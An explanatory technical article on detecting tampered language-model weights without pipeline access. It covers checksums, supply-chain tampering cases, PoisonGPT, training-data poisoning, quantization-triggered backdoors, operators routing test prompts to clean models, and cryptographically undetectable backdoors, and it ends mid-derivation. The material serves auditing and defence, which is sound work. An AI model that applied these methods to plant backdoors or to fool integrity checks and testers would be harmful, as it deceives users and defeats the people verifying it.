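# Detecting tampered model weights without access to the build pipeline

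## Weights, checksums and what different testers can see

A company hires an outside security tester to confirm, among other things, that its customer-service chatbot runs untampered weights. Weights are the numbers a language model learned in training, and they determine how it answers. Someone who alters them can make the model give false answers on a single subject or plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The tester is given two weeks, the chatbot's network address and an access key.

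Users can check ordinary software by computing a checksum, a short value that depends on every byte of the file, and comparing it with the one the publisher posted. The contract doesn't specify whether the tester has a file to check or when the tampering happened, and both affect whether this method helps here. Timing matters because a checksum computed after the tampering will match the tampered file.

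OWASP (2026), an open-source security community, ranks the main risks to applications built on language models in its Top 10 for LLM Applications. The 2026 edition includes supply chain risks and data and model poisoning, the two entries closest to the customer's request, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

### What a model file contains

A weights file is a long list of labeled numbers. The *Safetensors documentation* from Hugging Face, which runs the largest public hub for downloadable models, gives a toy example with two arrays, one named "embedding" that holds four zeros and one named "attention" that holds six. A short program saves both to a file called model.safetensors. The first eight bytes of a safetensors file give the length of a header, which describes the arrays in a plain text format, and the numbers come after the header. Changing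 one of the ten zeros to a one would be a small example of weight tampering. A real model has billions of these numbers, and nobody can tell by looking which ones have been changed.

Weights need other components to run. A configuration file specifies the model's shape, such as the number of layers. A tokenizer splits text into tokens, the word fragments that the model handles as numbers. A chat template converts the separate user and assistant turns of a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that the model expects. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, two models can need different formats even when both started from the same base model.

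The chat template also needs checking. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, point out that most templates are small programs, with conditions and loops, that run on every request before the model receives the user's text. An attacker can therefore change what the chatbot does by adding a hidden instruction to the template, without changing any weights. The customer asked about weights, but presumably wants to know about this kind of tampering too. In GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, the template is in the same file as the weights, the tokenizer and the description of the architecture. In other formats these are separate files, and a tester has to check each one.

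### What a checksum comparison establishes

The usual checksum for model files is SHA-256, one of the hash functions in the *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012) from NIST, the US standards institute. The function pads the file to a whole number of 512-bit blocks and processes them in order. Each block changes a 256-bit running value, and the final value is the checksum, usually written as 64 hexadecimal characters. The checksum is that length even for a model with 70 billion weights, which fills about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

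Two properties make such a short value useful. Any change to the file will almost certainly produce a different checksum, and it is computationally infeasible, in NIST's terms, to construct a file that has a given checksum or to find two different files that share one. An attacker therefore cannot keep adjusting a tampered model until its checksum matches the original. To make the comparison succeed, the attacker has to interfere somewhere other than the hash function.

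The tester computes the checksum of the file in hand and compares it with the published value, the reference checksum. Hugging Face provides this reference with the file. According to its *Xet History & Overview*, the repository keeps a small pointer for each large file, which holds the SHA-256 of the contents and the size in bytes. Tools can automate this check. For example, *hf-fetch-model 0.9.2*, a download library documented on docs.rs, computes the SHA-256 of what it has downloaded and returns an error if the value differs from the hub's.

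A mismatch means that the file differs from the one used to compute the reference checksum. This doesn't prove an attack, because a broken download or a newer version of the model also produces a mismatch. A match means that the file has not changed since somebody computed the reference checksum, but it doesn't rule out earlier tampering. The standard's digests are likewise meant only to detect changes "since the digests were generated".

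A model is usually several files, so one checksum is often not enough. A tester who hashes only the weights will miss an altered tokenizer. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a manifest that lists every file with its hash. A single signature covers the whole list. A signature is a cryptographic statement that the holder of a key or identity approved particular bytes.

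### From training data to the endpoint

The build pipeline is the series of steps and machines that turn data and code into a released model, ending with packaging and signing. Developers differ in the details, but the full path from raw text to a working chatbot is roughly as follows.

1. The developer collects and filters the training data.
2. Training code runs over the data for weeks or months and saves the resulting weights.
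3. The developer fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it follow instructions.
4. Somebody converts the weights to another file format or to a lower numerical precision. The reduction in precision, quantization, makes the model cheaper to run.
5. The developer packages the weights with the configuration, tokenizer and template. This is where the checksum normally comes in, along with the signature if there is one.
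6. The developer uploads the package to a hub, which records its own SHA-256 for each large file.
7. An operator copies the files to its servers, loads the weights into memory and opens an endpoint, the network address that accepts prompts and returns answers.

If a company does not release its model's weights, outsiders have no file to check, so a checksum would be of little use to them even if the company published one.

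Placing the checksum at step 5 matches what vendors describe. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a procedure in which hashing begins once a model "is ready for deployment", and NVIDIA hashes and signs the models in its NGC catalogue as part of publishing them. Hashing can also start earlier. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing project Sigstore, describes a library that lets a training program sign a model automatically when saving it. This shortens the unprotected period between saving and packaging. It does not protect steps 1 and 2, because a model trained on poisoned data still gets a valid hash when the program saves it. Google (2023) lists a compromised training process and compromised source control among the attacks that model signing does not address.

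*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes extending the record to earlier stages of the pipeline. The developer would record the digests of the datasets, the version of the training scripts and the software environment, and bind them to the digest of the output file. The paper is a four-page proposal with a plan for testing it, so it shows what developers could record but not how many do. It also acknowledges that integrity checks alone cannot rule out a backdoor.

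Conversion is the step most likely to confuse a tester, because it often happens after publication and is done by someone other than the developer. Model developers typically release full-precision weights, and volunteers convert these into the compressed files that people run. Fogel and colleagues counted over 1.8 million GGUF files on Hugging Face in April 2026, across roughly 180,000 repositories. A converted file has different bytes from the original, so its checksum differs even if no one has tampered with it. The tester therefore can't check it against the developer's checksum, only against the converter's, which is only as trustworthy as the converter. OWASP's *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, the supply chain entry in the previous edition of the list, already includes shared conversion services among the places where attackers can tamper with a model.

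### Three levels of access

An endpoint-only tester can send prompts and read answers, but has neither the model files nor the operator's records. Some endpoints also return log probabilities, which express the probability the model assigned to a token it produced or might have produced. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveyed eleven providers in March 2025 and found that seven returned log probabilities in some form, two of them for a single token only. Amazon's Bedrock, Nebius, Mistral and Anthropic returned none. Providers can also withdraw such data. Several large ones removed or restricted an adjustable setting after researchers showed how to use it to reconstruct a model's full output scores. Answers, log probabilities and response times can all be evidence about a model, but none of them is part of the weights file, so this tester cannot compute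 the file's SHA-256 checksum.

The customer usually cannot supply the weights file. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical advisory firm whose assistant, built on another company's model, begins steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm has the logs, the system prompt (the assistant's standing instructions), the document store and a record of every tool the assistant used, but not the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun consider this the most common position in practice. A tester who receives everything such a firm holds is much better informed but still cannot hash the weights.

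A file holder, such as anyone who downloads an open-weight model, has the model files but no access to the build pipeline. They can recompute checksums, read the template line by line, examine the weights and run the model on their own hardware. They cannot see the training data, the training run or what happened on the machine that produced the reference checksum. Their checksum also covers only the copy on their own disk, so it cannot show whether a chatbot's endpoint is running the same files.

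An insider, such as an employee or an auditor whom the company lets in, has access to the build pipeline, the serving machines, or both. An insider with access to both can hash the weights as they leave training, hash them again on the server that loads them, and compare the two. In practice, inside access tends to be partial. For example, a company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model can show a tester the file on its server, but it has no training records. Outsiders have to negotiate for any inside access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a series of assurance levels for audits of AI companies. At the lowest level, the auditor works for a few weeks with access to the company's API and a limited amount of non-public information. The next level takes months and includes samples of training logs.

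The technical literature describes this kind of access as black-box, grey-box or white-box, but these terms fit the present problem badly because authors define white-box differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines it as full access to the running system, including its weights, and puts training data and documentation in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access. Under that definition, a person who has downloaded a model has white-box access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun include the training data and the pipeline in white-box access, so under their definition the same person has only part of it, a mixed situation they acknowledge is common. The difference hardly matters for a checksum comparison, since a person with only the model file and an insider with pipeline access both have bytes to hash. It matters a great deal if somebody altered the model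 during training, because only the insider can examine that stage.

### Four tampering cases

Attackers, and sometimes operators, can interfere at different points along the path from data to endpoint. Four cases need separate names.

- In an edit after publication, someone alters a file whose reference checksum is already public in a place the attacker does not control.
- In a joint replacement, the attacker replaces both the file and its reference checksum, so that the two agree.
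- In an edit before hashing, someone tampers inside the build pipeline before the developer computes the checksum, which is then correct for the tampered file.
- In a swap at serving, the endpoint runs different weights from those that the operator published or promised, whatever the checksum of the published file.

To edit weights before they are hashed, an attacker needs access to the developer or one of its suppliers. OWASP's 2025 supply chain entry describes a hypothetical attack in which someone infiltrates a supplier and compromises the production of an adapter, a small set of extra weights that a customer later merges into a larger model. A customer can therefore receive a tampered component from the legitimate supplier through its usual distribution channel.

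A swap at serving doesn't require an intruder, because the operator can make it. Cai and colleagues give the obvious motive, which is that a smaller or more heavily compressed model costs less to run and the user may not notice. They also mention that an operator may reroute requests to another version of the model when the advertised one is busy. The chatbot's owner in the opening example may not be dealing with the operator directly. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) concerns gateways, services that pass a customer's requests on to other companies' endpoints, and treats the covert replacement of the model behind them as financially motivated. If the owner buys through a gateway, the firm that bills them may not hold the weights, and the tester will have to find out who does before asking for a checksum.

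## How tampered weights can have a valid checksum

Suppose the tester finds out who holds the weights and receives the model. It consists of three files, and the developer has published a SHA-256 checksum for each. The checksums shown here are made up and shortened to four characters.

- config.json: 5b0e
- tokenizer.json: 91d7
- model.safetensors: c42a

An attacker changes one weight in model.safetensors from 0.23 to 0.61 to make the chatbot tell customers the wrong refund deadline. A real attack would usually change many more weights. The file's checksum becomes 08f3, and the other two files don't change.

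The tester will discover the change by comparing the altered file's hash, 08f3, with the original's, c42a. To prevent this, the attacker can either create an altered file that still hashes to c42a or make sure nobody compares the two hashes.

### Why attackers leave the hash function alone

SHA-256 has 2^256 possible outputs, which for practical purposes behave like random numbers. Each altered file therefore has a 1 in 2^256 chance of hashing to the published value, so an attacker would need, on average, about 2^256 attempts, or roughly 10^77. An attacker can easily produce candidates, for example by nudging unimportant weights, but nobody can produce anywhere near that many.

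NIST's *Hash Functions* gives a slightly lower figure for an attacker who has the original file and wants a second preimage, which is a different file with the same checksum. The strength of SHA-256 against this attack is 256 − L(M) bits, where L(M) is the base-2 logarithm of the number of 512-bit blocks in the file. A 140-gigabyte model has about 2.2 billion blocks, or 2^31, so the attacker would need about 2^225 attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts per second would take more than 10^42 years.

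Finding any two files that share a checksum is much easier than finding a file that matches a particular checksum. Among N files there are N(N − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair has a 1 in 2^256 chance of matching. With N = 2^128 there are about 2^255 pairs, so a match becomes likely. The same machine would need about ten trillion years to compute that many checksums.

A collision occurs when two different files have the same checksum. It would help only an attacker who makes both files. A dishonest developer could prepare a clean model and a tampered one with the same checksum, show reviewers the clean one, and send customers the tampered one. Somebody who edits another developer's model can't do this, because the original file and its checksum already exist.

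MD5 and SHA-1 no longer resist collisions. Wikipedia's *Comparison of SHA functions* lists the work needed to find one as at most 2^18 operations (about 262,000) for MD5 and less than 2^63 for SHA-1. NIST deprecated SHA-1 in 2011 and disallowed it for digital signatures at the end of 2013. NIST's table still gives SHA-1 a strength of 160 − L(M) bits against second preimages, so a SHA-1 checksum can still expose an outsider's edit, but it can't rule out that a developer made two versions of the model with the same checksum. A tester who receives only an MD5 or SHA-1 checksum should ask for a SHA-256 one.

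Cryptographers have broken versions of SHA-256 that run fewer than the standard 64 rounds. U.Today's *Bitcoin (BTC) Receives Massive Warning as SHA-256 Collision Raises Questions* (2024) describes a practical collision for 31 rounds. The encyclopedia article *SHA-2* lists a 2011 preimage attack on 52 rounds, but neither attack works on the full function.

AI systems have recently contributed to cryptanalysis, but the results do not affect model checksums. In *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto*, Aumasson (2026) discusses a July attack by Anthropic's model on seven of the ten rounds of the cipher AES-128 and sees no threat to the full cipher. A November result from Anthropic affects only lattice-based encryption. That attack would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe contains, according to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*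 (2026).

Attackers therefore go around the hash function. They interfere with the bytes that somebody hashes, or with the value that somebody compares them to.

### Edit after publication

The attacker breaks into a download mirror and replaces model.safetensors. The developer's own website, which the attacker doesn't control, still lists c42a. The tester downloads the file from the mirror, computes 08f3 and sees the mismatch. The other two checksums match, so the tester also knows which file to examine. A comparison with a clean copy, number by number, would then find the changed weight. (Searching a file for edits without a clean copy is harder, and a later section covers it.)

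Anyone with the altered file and the developer's checksum can notice this kind of tampering.

*PoisonGPT* (Huynh and Hardouin, 2023) shows how small such an edit can be. Huynh and Hardouin made GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They used Rank-One Model Editing, which changes a factual association by adding a correction to a single weight matrix. The model still answered other questions normally, and its accuracy on ToxiGen, a benchmark for toxic language, differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

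That figure is weaker evidence than it might appear, because a benchmark for toxic language is unlikely to detect a false claim about the moon. The result mainly shows that the edit didn't change other behaviour. A single question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but it is hard for a tester to know which of countless possible questions to ask.

Huynh and Hardouin uploaded the model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", which is "EleutherAI" without the second "h". According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, the page warned visitors that this was not the real EleutherAI. Hugging Face disabled the repository after the two publicly described the model as malicious. Their company, Mithril Security, had a commercial interest in the problem because it was developing a tool to certify where models come from.

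A checksum would have exposed PoisonGPT only if the user had compared it with the value in the genuine repository, which was for the unedited weights. The imitation repository listed the checksum of the edited weights, so a comparison with that value would have succeeded. A user who had overlooked the missing letter would probably have used the imitation's value, and would have been in the same position as the victim of a joint replacement.

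### Joint replacement

This time the attacker controls the page that holds both the file and its checksum. They upload the altered model.safetensors, and the page now lists its checksum, 08f3, either because the attacker entered it or because the hub computed it automatically. The tester computes the checksum, sees that it matches the one listed, and finds no problem.

To notice the tampering, the tester needs to get the checksum c42a from somewhere the attacker couldn't change, such as an old download, a note a colleague made before the attack, or the developer's separate website. A second copy on the compromised page wouldn't help, nor would repeating the check against that page.

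An attacker can get this control by taking over a supplier's account, which OWASP lists as a supply chain risk. *Position*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML on the supply chain for open models, also lists replacing a published model with a malicious one. It reports that attackers have already exploited some of the risks it describes.

*Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025) describes how an attacker can take over an abandoned name on Hugging Face without breaking into anything. Programs usually fetch a model by its author's name and the model's name. If the author deletes their account, an attacker can register the old name and upload a different model at the same address. Any program that still uses that address then downloads the attacker's files.

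Whether users get a warning depends on how the author gives up the account. If the author deletes it without moving the model, programs that request the model receive an error until somebody registers the name again. If the author first transfers the model to another organization, Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, so programs keep working even after the author deletes the old account. When the attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and programs start downloading the attacker's model with no interruption.

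Saraf and Balassiano of Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both platforms offered models from Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. The researchers registered abandoned account names, uploaded models containing a hidden program that connected back to their machines, and deployed the models. On both platforms, they gained access to the environment that ran the endpoint. They also found thousands of open-source repositories that referred to account names that could be registered again. They reported the problem in February 2025 to Google, which now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment.

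Their models carried executable code, and they did not test altered weights. But an attacker who controls which files a platform loads can also replace the weights. The hub computes a SHA-256 value for the new file as it did for the old one, so a download tool that compares the file with the hub's current record will report success.

Saraf and Balassiano recommend that developers pin a model to a specific commit, a saved state of the repository, which gives them an independent reference. Git, the version-control system behind these repositories, identifies each commit by a hash that depends on the repository's contents, including the small pointer file with the SHA-256 of the weights. The attacker's new repository doesn't contain the old commit, so a pinned request fails instead of returning the wrong model. This works only if the developer recorded the commit before the attacker took over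 the name.

One recommendation is to keep a copy of the weights in storage that the organization controls. This protects against later replacement, but a copy made after the tampering will preserve the attacker's version.

### Edit before hashing

Now the attacker gets into the developer's build pipeline and changes the weight after training but before packaging. The developer, unaware of the change, hashes the altered file and publishes the result, 08f3. Every download matches this checksum, and an independent copy of it no longer helps because that copy is also 08f3.

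The checksum c42a exists only if the training program hashed the weights when it saved them. If it did, an insider can compare c42a with the checksum computed at packaging and establish that the file changed in between. An outsider can't make this comparison because they don't have c42a. An attacker who steals the developer's signing identity can also add a valid signature, which a later section covers.

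If the training data was poisoned, even an insider has nothing to compare 08f3 with, because it is the only checksum the weights have had and no clean version exists. The attacker may not need access to the developer's systems, because developers collect much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish a page that ends up in the collection.

Researchers used to express the number of pages an attacker would need as a percentage of the training data. This suggested that large models were safer, because a fixed percentage of a huge dataset is a huge number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

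The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). Larger models received proportionally more text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the main runs. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The intended backdoor would make a model write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

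They gave each model 300 test prompts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of its output, a measure of how improbable the text is. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, models of every size showed increases above 200 by the end of training, but with 100 documents the attack failed.

Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The largest model saw over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also poisoned fine-tuning data to make a model comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

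The study has important limits. Making a model output gibberish is easy and fairly harmless, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as inserting flaws into code. The researchers also didn't test whether a backdoor from the initial training survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. An attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, which Anthropic considers a bigger obstacle than writing them.

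So the study doesn't show that someone could poison a current commercial chatbot with 250 web pages. But the checksum would be valid however many pages it took. An insider might find the poisoned documents in the training data. Anyone who runs the model might come across the trigger, but ordinary tests are likely to miss it.

### Swap at serving

In this case the three published files are clean, and model.safetensors has the checksum c42a. But the operator's server runs the chatbot from a different file, perhaps the altered one with the checksum 08f3 or one for a cheaper model. A file holder who downloads the published version still gets a matching checksum.

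An insider can find the discrepancy only by hashing the file that the server loads. Hashing a copy sent by the operator isn't enough, because an operator who has swapped the model can send the clean version. A tester who can only query the endpoint can still catch some swaps by comparing answers statistically, as a later section explains.

An intruder can cause the same situation by editing the operator's copy on the server. The file holder, whose own download is clean, cannot tell this apart from a swap by the operator.

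The table shows what each tester can detect with checksums alone. For the rows on edits after publication and joint replacements, we assume that the file holder has the altered copy. We also assume that the insider can access both the build pipeline and the serving machines.

| Tampering | Endpoint-only tester | File holder | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit after publication | Not detectable | Detectable | Detectable |
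| Joint replacement | Not detectable | Only with an independent reference | Detectable, if the developer's build records or original files survive |
| Edit before hashing | Not detectable | Not detectable | Only with an independent reference from before the edit; none exists if the training data was poisoned |
| Swap at serving | Not detectable | Not detectable | Detectable |

### Conversion changes the checksum without tampering

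A tester can also mistake a harmless mismatch for evidence of an attack. If a volunteer converts the clean model to a single GGUF file, none of the developer's three checksums matches it, even if every weight is the same.

Quantization changes the numbers as well. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (Dardini, Stanzione et al., 2026) gives the basic formula as ŵ = s × round(w/s), where w is the original weight, s is a scaling factor and ŵ is the result. With s = 0.1, weights of 0.23 and 0.18 both become 0.2. Many full-precision models therefore produce the same quantized model, so nobody can recover the original weights from the quantized file to check them against c42a.

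This loss of information can also hide small edits. If the attacker had changed the weight from 0.23 to 0.18, the full-precision checksum would have changed but the quantized file would have been identical. The attacker actually changed it to 0.61, which becomes 0.6, so that edit survives quantization.

Someone who has the volunteer's file can still check the conversion. They download the developer's original, confirm that its checksum is c42a, repeat the conversion and compare the result with the volunteer's file. If the two match, the volunteer added nothing. The repeat conversion must use the same tool, version and settings, so a mismatch may only mean that the volunteer used a different version of the tool.

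The check is worthwhile because attackers can use a converter to tamper with a model. OWASP cites an attack, published by the security company HiddenLayer, that uses a conversion service to insert malware into a model. SC Media's *Inside an AI supply chain meltdown* identifies the affected tool as Hugging Face's SFConvertbot, which converts models to the safetensors format. Unlike some older formats, safetensors cannot run hidden code when a program loads it, but this doesn't protect users if the conversion itself is compromised.

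### Models that misbehave only after quantization

Repeating a conversion can expose a dishonest converter, but not a developer who designed the model to behave harmfully after conversion. Researchers have shown that a model can pass tests at full precision and then behave harmfully once an innocent user quantizes it.

The attack relies on the information that quantization discards. With s = 0.1, a weight can be anywhere between about 0.15 and 0.25 without affecting the quantized file. Dardini and colleagues group all the full-precision models that produce the same quantized model and prove that models in the same group can behave differently. The proof takes one weight that affects the model's output and moves it within its interval, which changes the full-precision model's behavior but not the quantized model. A real model has billions of weights, each with its own interval, so an attacker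 has a lot of freedom to make the full-precision version look harmless while the quantized version stays harmful.

*Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) demonstrated the attack on a model that writes code. The share of its code that was secure fell from 82.6% at full precision to less than 3% after a common form of 8-bit quantization. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to GGUF, which uses more complicated quantization methods that earlier versions had not worked on. They tested three models and nine GGUF types. The gap between full-precision and quantized behaviour was 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting chosen content and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests. The smaller gap for refusals suggests that some behaviours are harder to hide this way.

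Dardini and colleagues applied the idea to translation models with about 1.2 or 1.3 billion parameters. In tests at full precision, the models never confused friendly and hostile forces when translating military messages from English to Ukrainian. After quantization, they reversed friend and enemy in up to 85.02% of cases. The researchers used synthetic messages and acknowledge that the regular wording may have made the attack easier to learn than real messages would.

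Every checksum can be valid in such an attack, because the developer is the attacker and edits the weights before hashing them. The full-precision file matches the checksum the developer published, and the quantized file matches the checksum an honest converter published. Safety tests run only on the full-precision file will miss the tampering, so the tests have to cover the exact file that the server loads.

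An attacker also needs some luck or inside knowledge. Dardini and colleagues found that the harmful behaviour survived some quantization methods better than others, depending on the model as well as the number of bits. An outsider who uploads a model to a public hub doesn't know which method each user will choose, so they can only target the common defaults. Quantization is also not suspicious in itself. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) cites a systematic study in which 4-bit quantization largely preserved trustworthiness, but warns that good scores on ordinary tasks can hide remaining risks.

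## Why an endpoint's answers cannot reveal the checksum

A tester who can only query the endpoint has no file to hash. Working out the checksum from the chatbot's answers is mathematically impossible, and asking the server for it relies on the operator's honesty. The tester can instead look for tampering directly by sending many prompts, but this works only if the tampering shows up often enough in the answers.

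### Different files can give the same answers

A checksum depends on the bytes in a file. Answers depend on the function that the weights compute, meaning which output goes with which input. Different bytes can compute the same function, as a very small network shows:

f(x) = a1·relu(w1·x) + a2·relu(w2·x)

This network has two hidden units, which are values computed between the input and the output. Each unit multiplies the input by a weight, and relu replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies the first unit by a1 and the second by a2, and adds the products.

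Take w1 = 2, w2 = −1, a1 = 3 and a2 = 4. For x = 5, the units output 10 and 0, so f(5) = 3·10 + 4·0 = 30. For x = −5, they output 0 and 5, so f(−5) = 3·0 + 4·5 = 20.

Swapping the units gives w1 = −1, w2 = 2, a1 = 4 and a2 = 3. Then f(5) = 4·0 + 3·10 = 30 and f(−5) = 4·5 + 3·0 = 20. The swap only changes the order of the two terms in the sum, so both networks give the same output for every x. But one file stores the numbers in the order 2, −1, 3, 4 and the other in the order −1, 2, 4, 3, so their checksums almost certainly differ. Even with the answer to every possible question, a tester couldn't tell which file the server had loaded.

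*Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) notes that this reordering works with any function in place of relu. A layer with d hidden units has d! orderings, according to *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026). For 100 units that is about 10^158, far more than the number of possible SHA-256 checksums. Relu also allows rescaling, so doubling w1 and halving a1 leaves every answer the same.

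Language models contain layers with thousands of hidden units that somebody could reorder in the same way. (Adding thousands of numbers in a different order can change the rounding slightly, but so can running the model on a different processor.)

An attacker gains nothing by reordering units, but the example rules out any method of computing the checksum from answers. Even someone who reconstructed all the weights from the answers couldn't recover their original order, and so couldn't reproduce the published checksum.

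A tester can identify the file more easily with a shortlist of candidates. Suppose the server must be running either the clean file, with checksum c42a, or the altered one, with checksum 08f3. The two give different refund deadlines, so one question can settle which it is. But this test only chooses between two known files, and a third file that gives the same deadline as the clean one would also pass.

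### A checksum from the server is only a claim

A chatbot asked directly for its checksum will probably refuse or make something up, because a language model generates text and doesn't read its own weights file. Cai and colleagues asked models easier questions about themselves. The models could usually name their family and developer, but they correctly answered questions about their size or quantization less than 5% of the time. Even family identification became much less accurate when the researchers added a system prompt telling Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA.

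The operator could instead set up a page that reports the checksum of the loaded file. This would help an honest operator notice that a server was still running last month's version, but a dishonest operator can make the page show c42a no matter what the server is running.

A tester who has the published file can choose a random number and ask the server to hash it together with the weights. The operator can't prepare the response in advance, and the tester can compute the correct one for comparison. A correct response shows that the operator has access to the clean file, but not that the chatbot uses it. The operator can compute the response from a clean copy and serve customers from the altered file.

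This problem is older than language models. *Attestation Waves* (2021), a paper on checking remote devices, describes a memory copy attack, in which a compromised machine computes the expected checksum from a clean copy of its code. One defence is to time the response, because working from a copy takes extra steps. *SAGE* (2022) applies this idea to GPUs, the processors that usually run language models. Its checksum program reads memory in an unpredictable order and includes its own position in the calculation, which slows an attacker who uses a copy.

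That checksum covers SAGE's own verification code, not a model's weights. The timing check also works only if the tester knows how quickly an untampered machine would respond. Over the internet, a response might be late because of a cheating operator, a slow connection or a busy server. Tying a checksum to the weights that produce the answers requires something like remote attestation, in which the processor signs a report of what it has loaded. This needs the operator's cooperation.

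An operator can use a clean copy to fool ordinary test prompts as well. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises likely test prompts, for example because they resemble questions from a known benchmark, and sends only those to the genuine model. If a tester takes 500 prompts from a public benchmark, all 500 answers could come from clean weights that no customer uses. Test prompts are harder to recognise if they look like real customers' questions and come from an ordinary account.

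### How many prompts it takes to find a trigger

Suppose the server treats all prompts alike and the weights contain a backdoor. If each test prompt independently contains the trigger with probability p, the probability that none of n prompts contains it is (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1/10,000, then 500 prompts all miss the trigger with probability 0.9999^500, or about 0.951. The tester finds the backdoor only about 5% of the time. To find it 95% of the time, they need 0.9999^n to be at most 0.05:

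n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999) ≈ 30,000

For small values of p, the number of prompts needed is roughly 3/p. Sending 30,000 prompts at one per second takes a little over eight hours, which fits easily into a two-week contract.

But p can be far smaller than this, and the tester doesn't know its value. Suppose the trigger is an exact sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000. Three random tokens match it with probability 1 in 10^15. A prompt of 100 random tokens has 98 places where the sequence could start, so p is about 10^−13 and the tester needs about 3 × 10^13 prompts. At a thousand prompts per second, that would take nearly a thousand years. Each extra token in the trigger multiplies the time by about 100,000.

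Real prompts aren't random tokens, so common phrases turn up much more often than they would in random text, and strange ones may never turn up. If the tester's way of writing prompts can't produce the trigger, the probability p that a prompt contains it is zero, and more prompts won't help. An attacker who plans to type the trigger themselves loses nothing by choosing a phrase that nobody else would write.

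Other kinds of tampering are much easier to find. The false refund deadline appears whenever somebody asks about that deadline. If 1 in 50 test prompts asks about it, a tester needs about 150 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the false answer. A tester who has some idea of what an attacker would want should therefore test for that rather than sample at random.

The formula also assumes that the tester will notice the effect. Gibberish is obvious, but a tester can easily miss a subtle flaw in code. If a triggered answer looks wrong only half the time, the tester needs about twice as many prompts.

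By the same calculation, if 500 prompts produce nothing suspicious, the tester can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.6% of similar prompts cause visible misbehaviour. This bound is useful for judging ordinary use, but it does almost nothing to rule out a rare trigger.

### The undetectable-backdoor theorem

For some backdoors, a clever search does no better than random prompts. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this under standard cryptographic assumptions. In its example, a bank hires another company to train a model for approving loans, and the company keeps a secret key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an application, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the model approves it.

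A backdoor is called undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a polynomial in a security parameter, such as the length of the key. The results depend on whether the tester can only query the model or also has its weights.

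For query access, the attacker adds a signature check to an existing model h. The new model reads part of its input as a message w, another part as a single bit y, and the rest as a signature σ:

- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), the output is (−1)^y, so the attacker chooses the answer through y;
- otherwise the output is h(w, y, σ), the same as before.

A tester has to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models differ. This is infeasible if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, and much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. The construction works for any model, even if the tester chooses each query based on earlier answers.

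Goldwasser and colleagues also give a simpler version that uses a secret pattern of n bits instead of the signature. An input chosen without knowledge of the pattern triggers the backdoor with probability 2^−n, so with 100 bits, p in the sampling formula is about 10^−30. Unlike the signature version, this version lets an observer who sees enough triggering inputs learn to make new ones.

Having the weights wouldn't help a tester forge a signature, but it might let them see that the model contains a signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the check. To fool a tester who has the weights, they use a different construction, for a network with one hidden layer in which each unit computes a cosine. Honest training draws the hidden layer's weights at random and then adjusts only the output weights.

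The attacker follows the training procedure exactly but rigs the random numbers. They choose a secret vector s and draw each unit's weights g so that the inner product of g and s is almost exactly a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input x then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus some number of full turns. With b as the unit's random offset:

cos(2π(⟨g, x + s⟩ + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))

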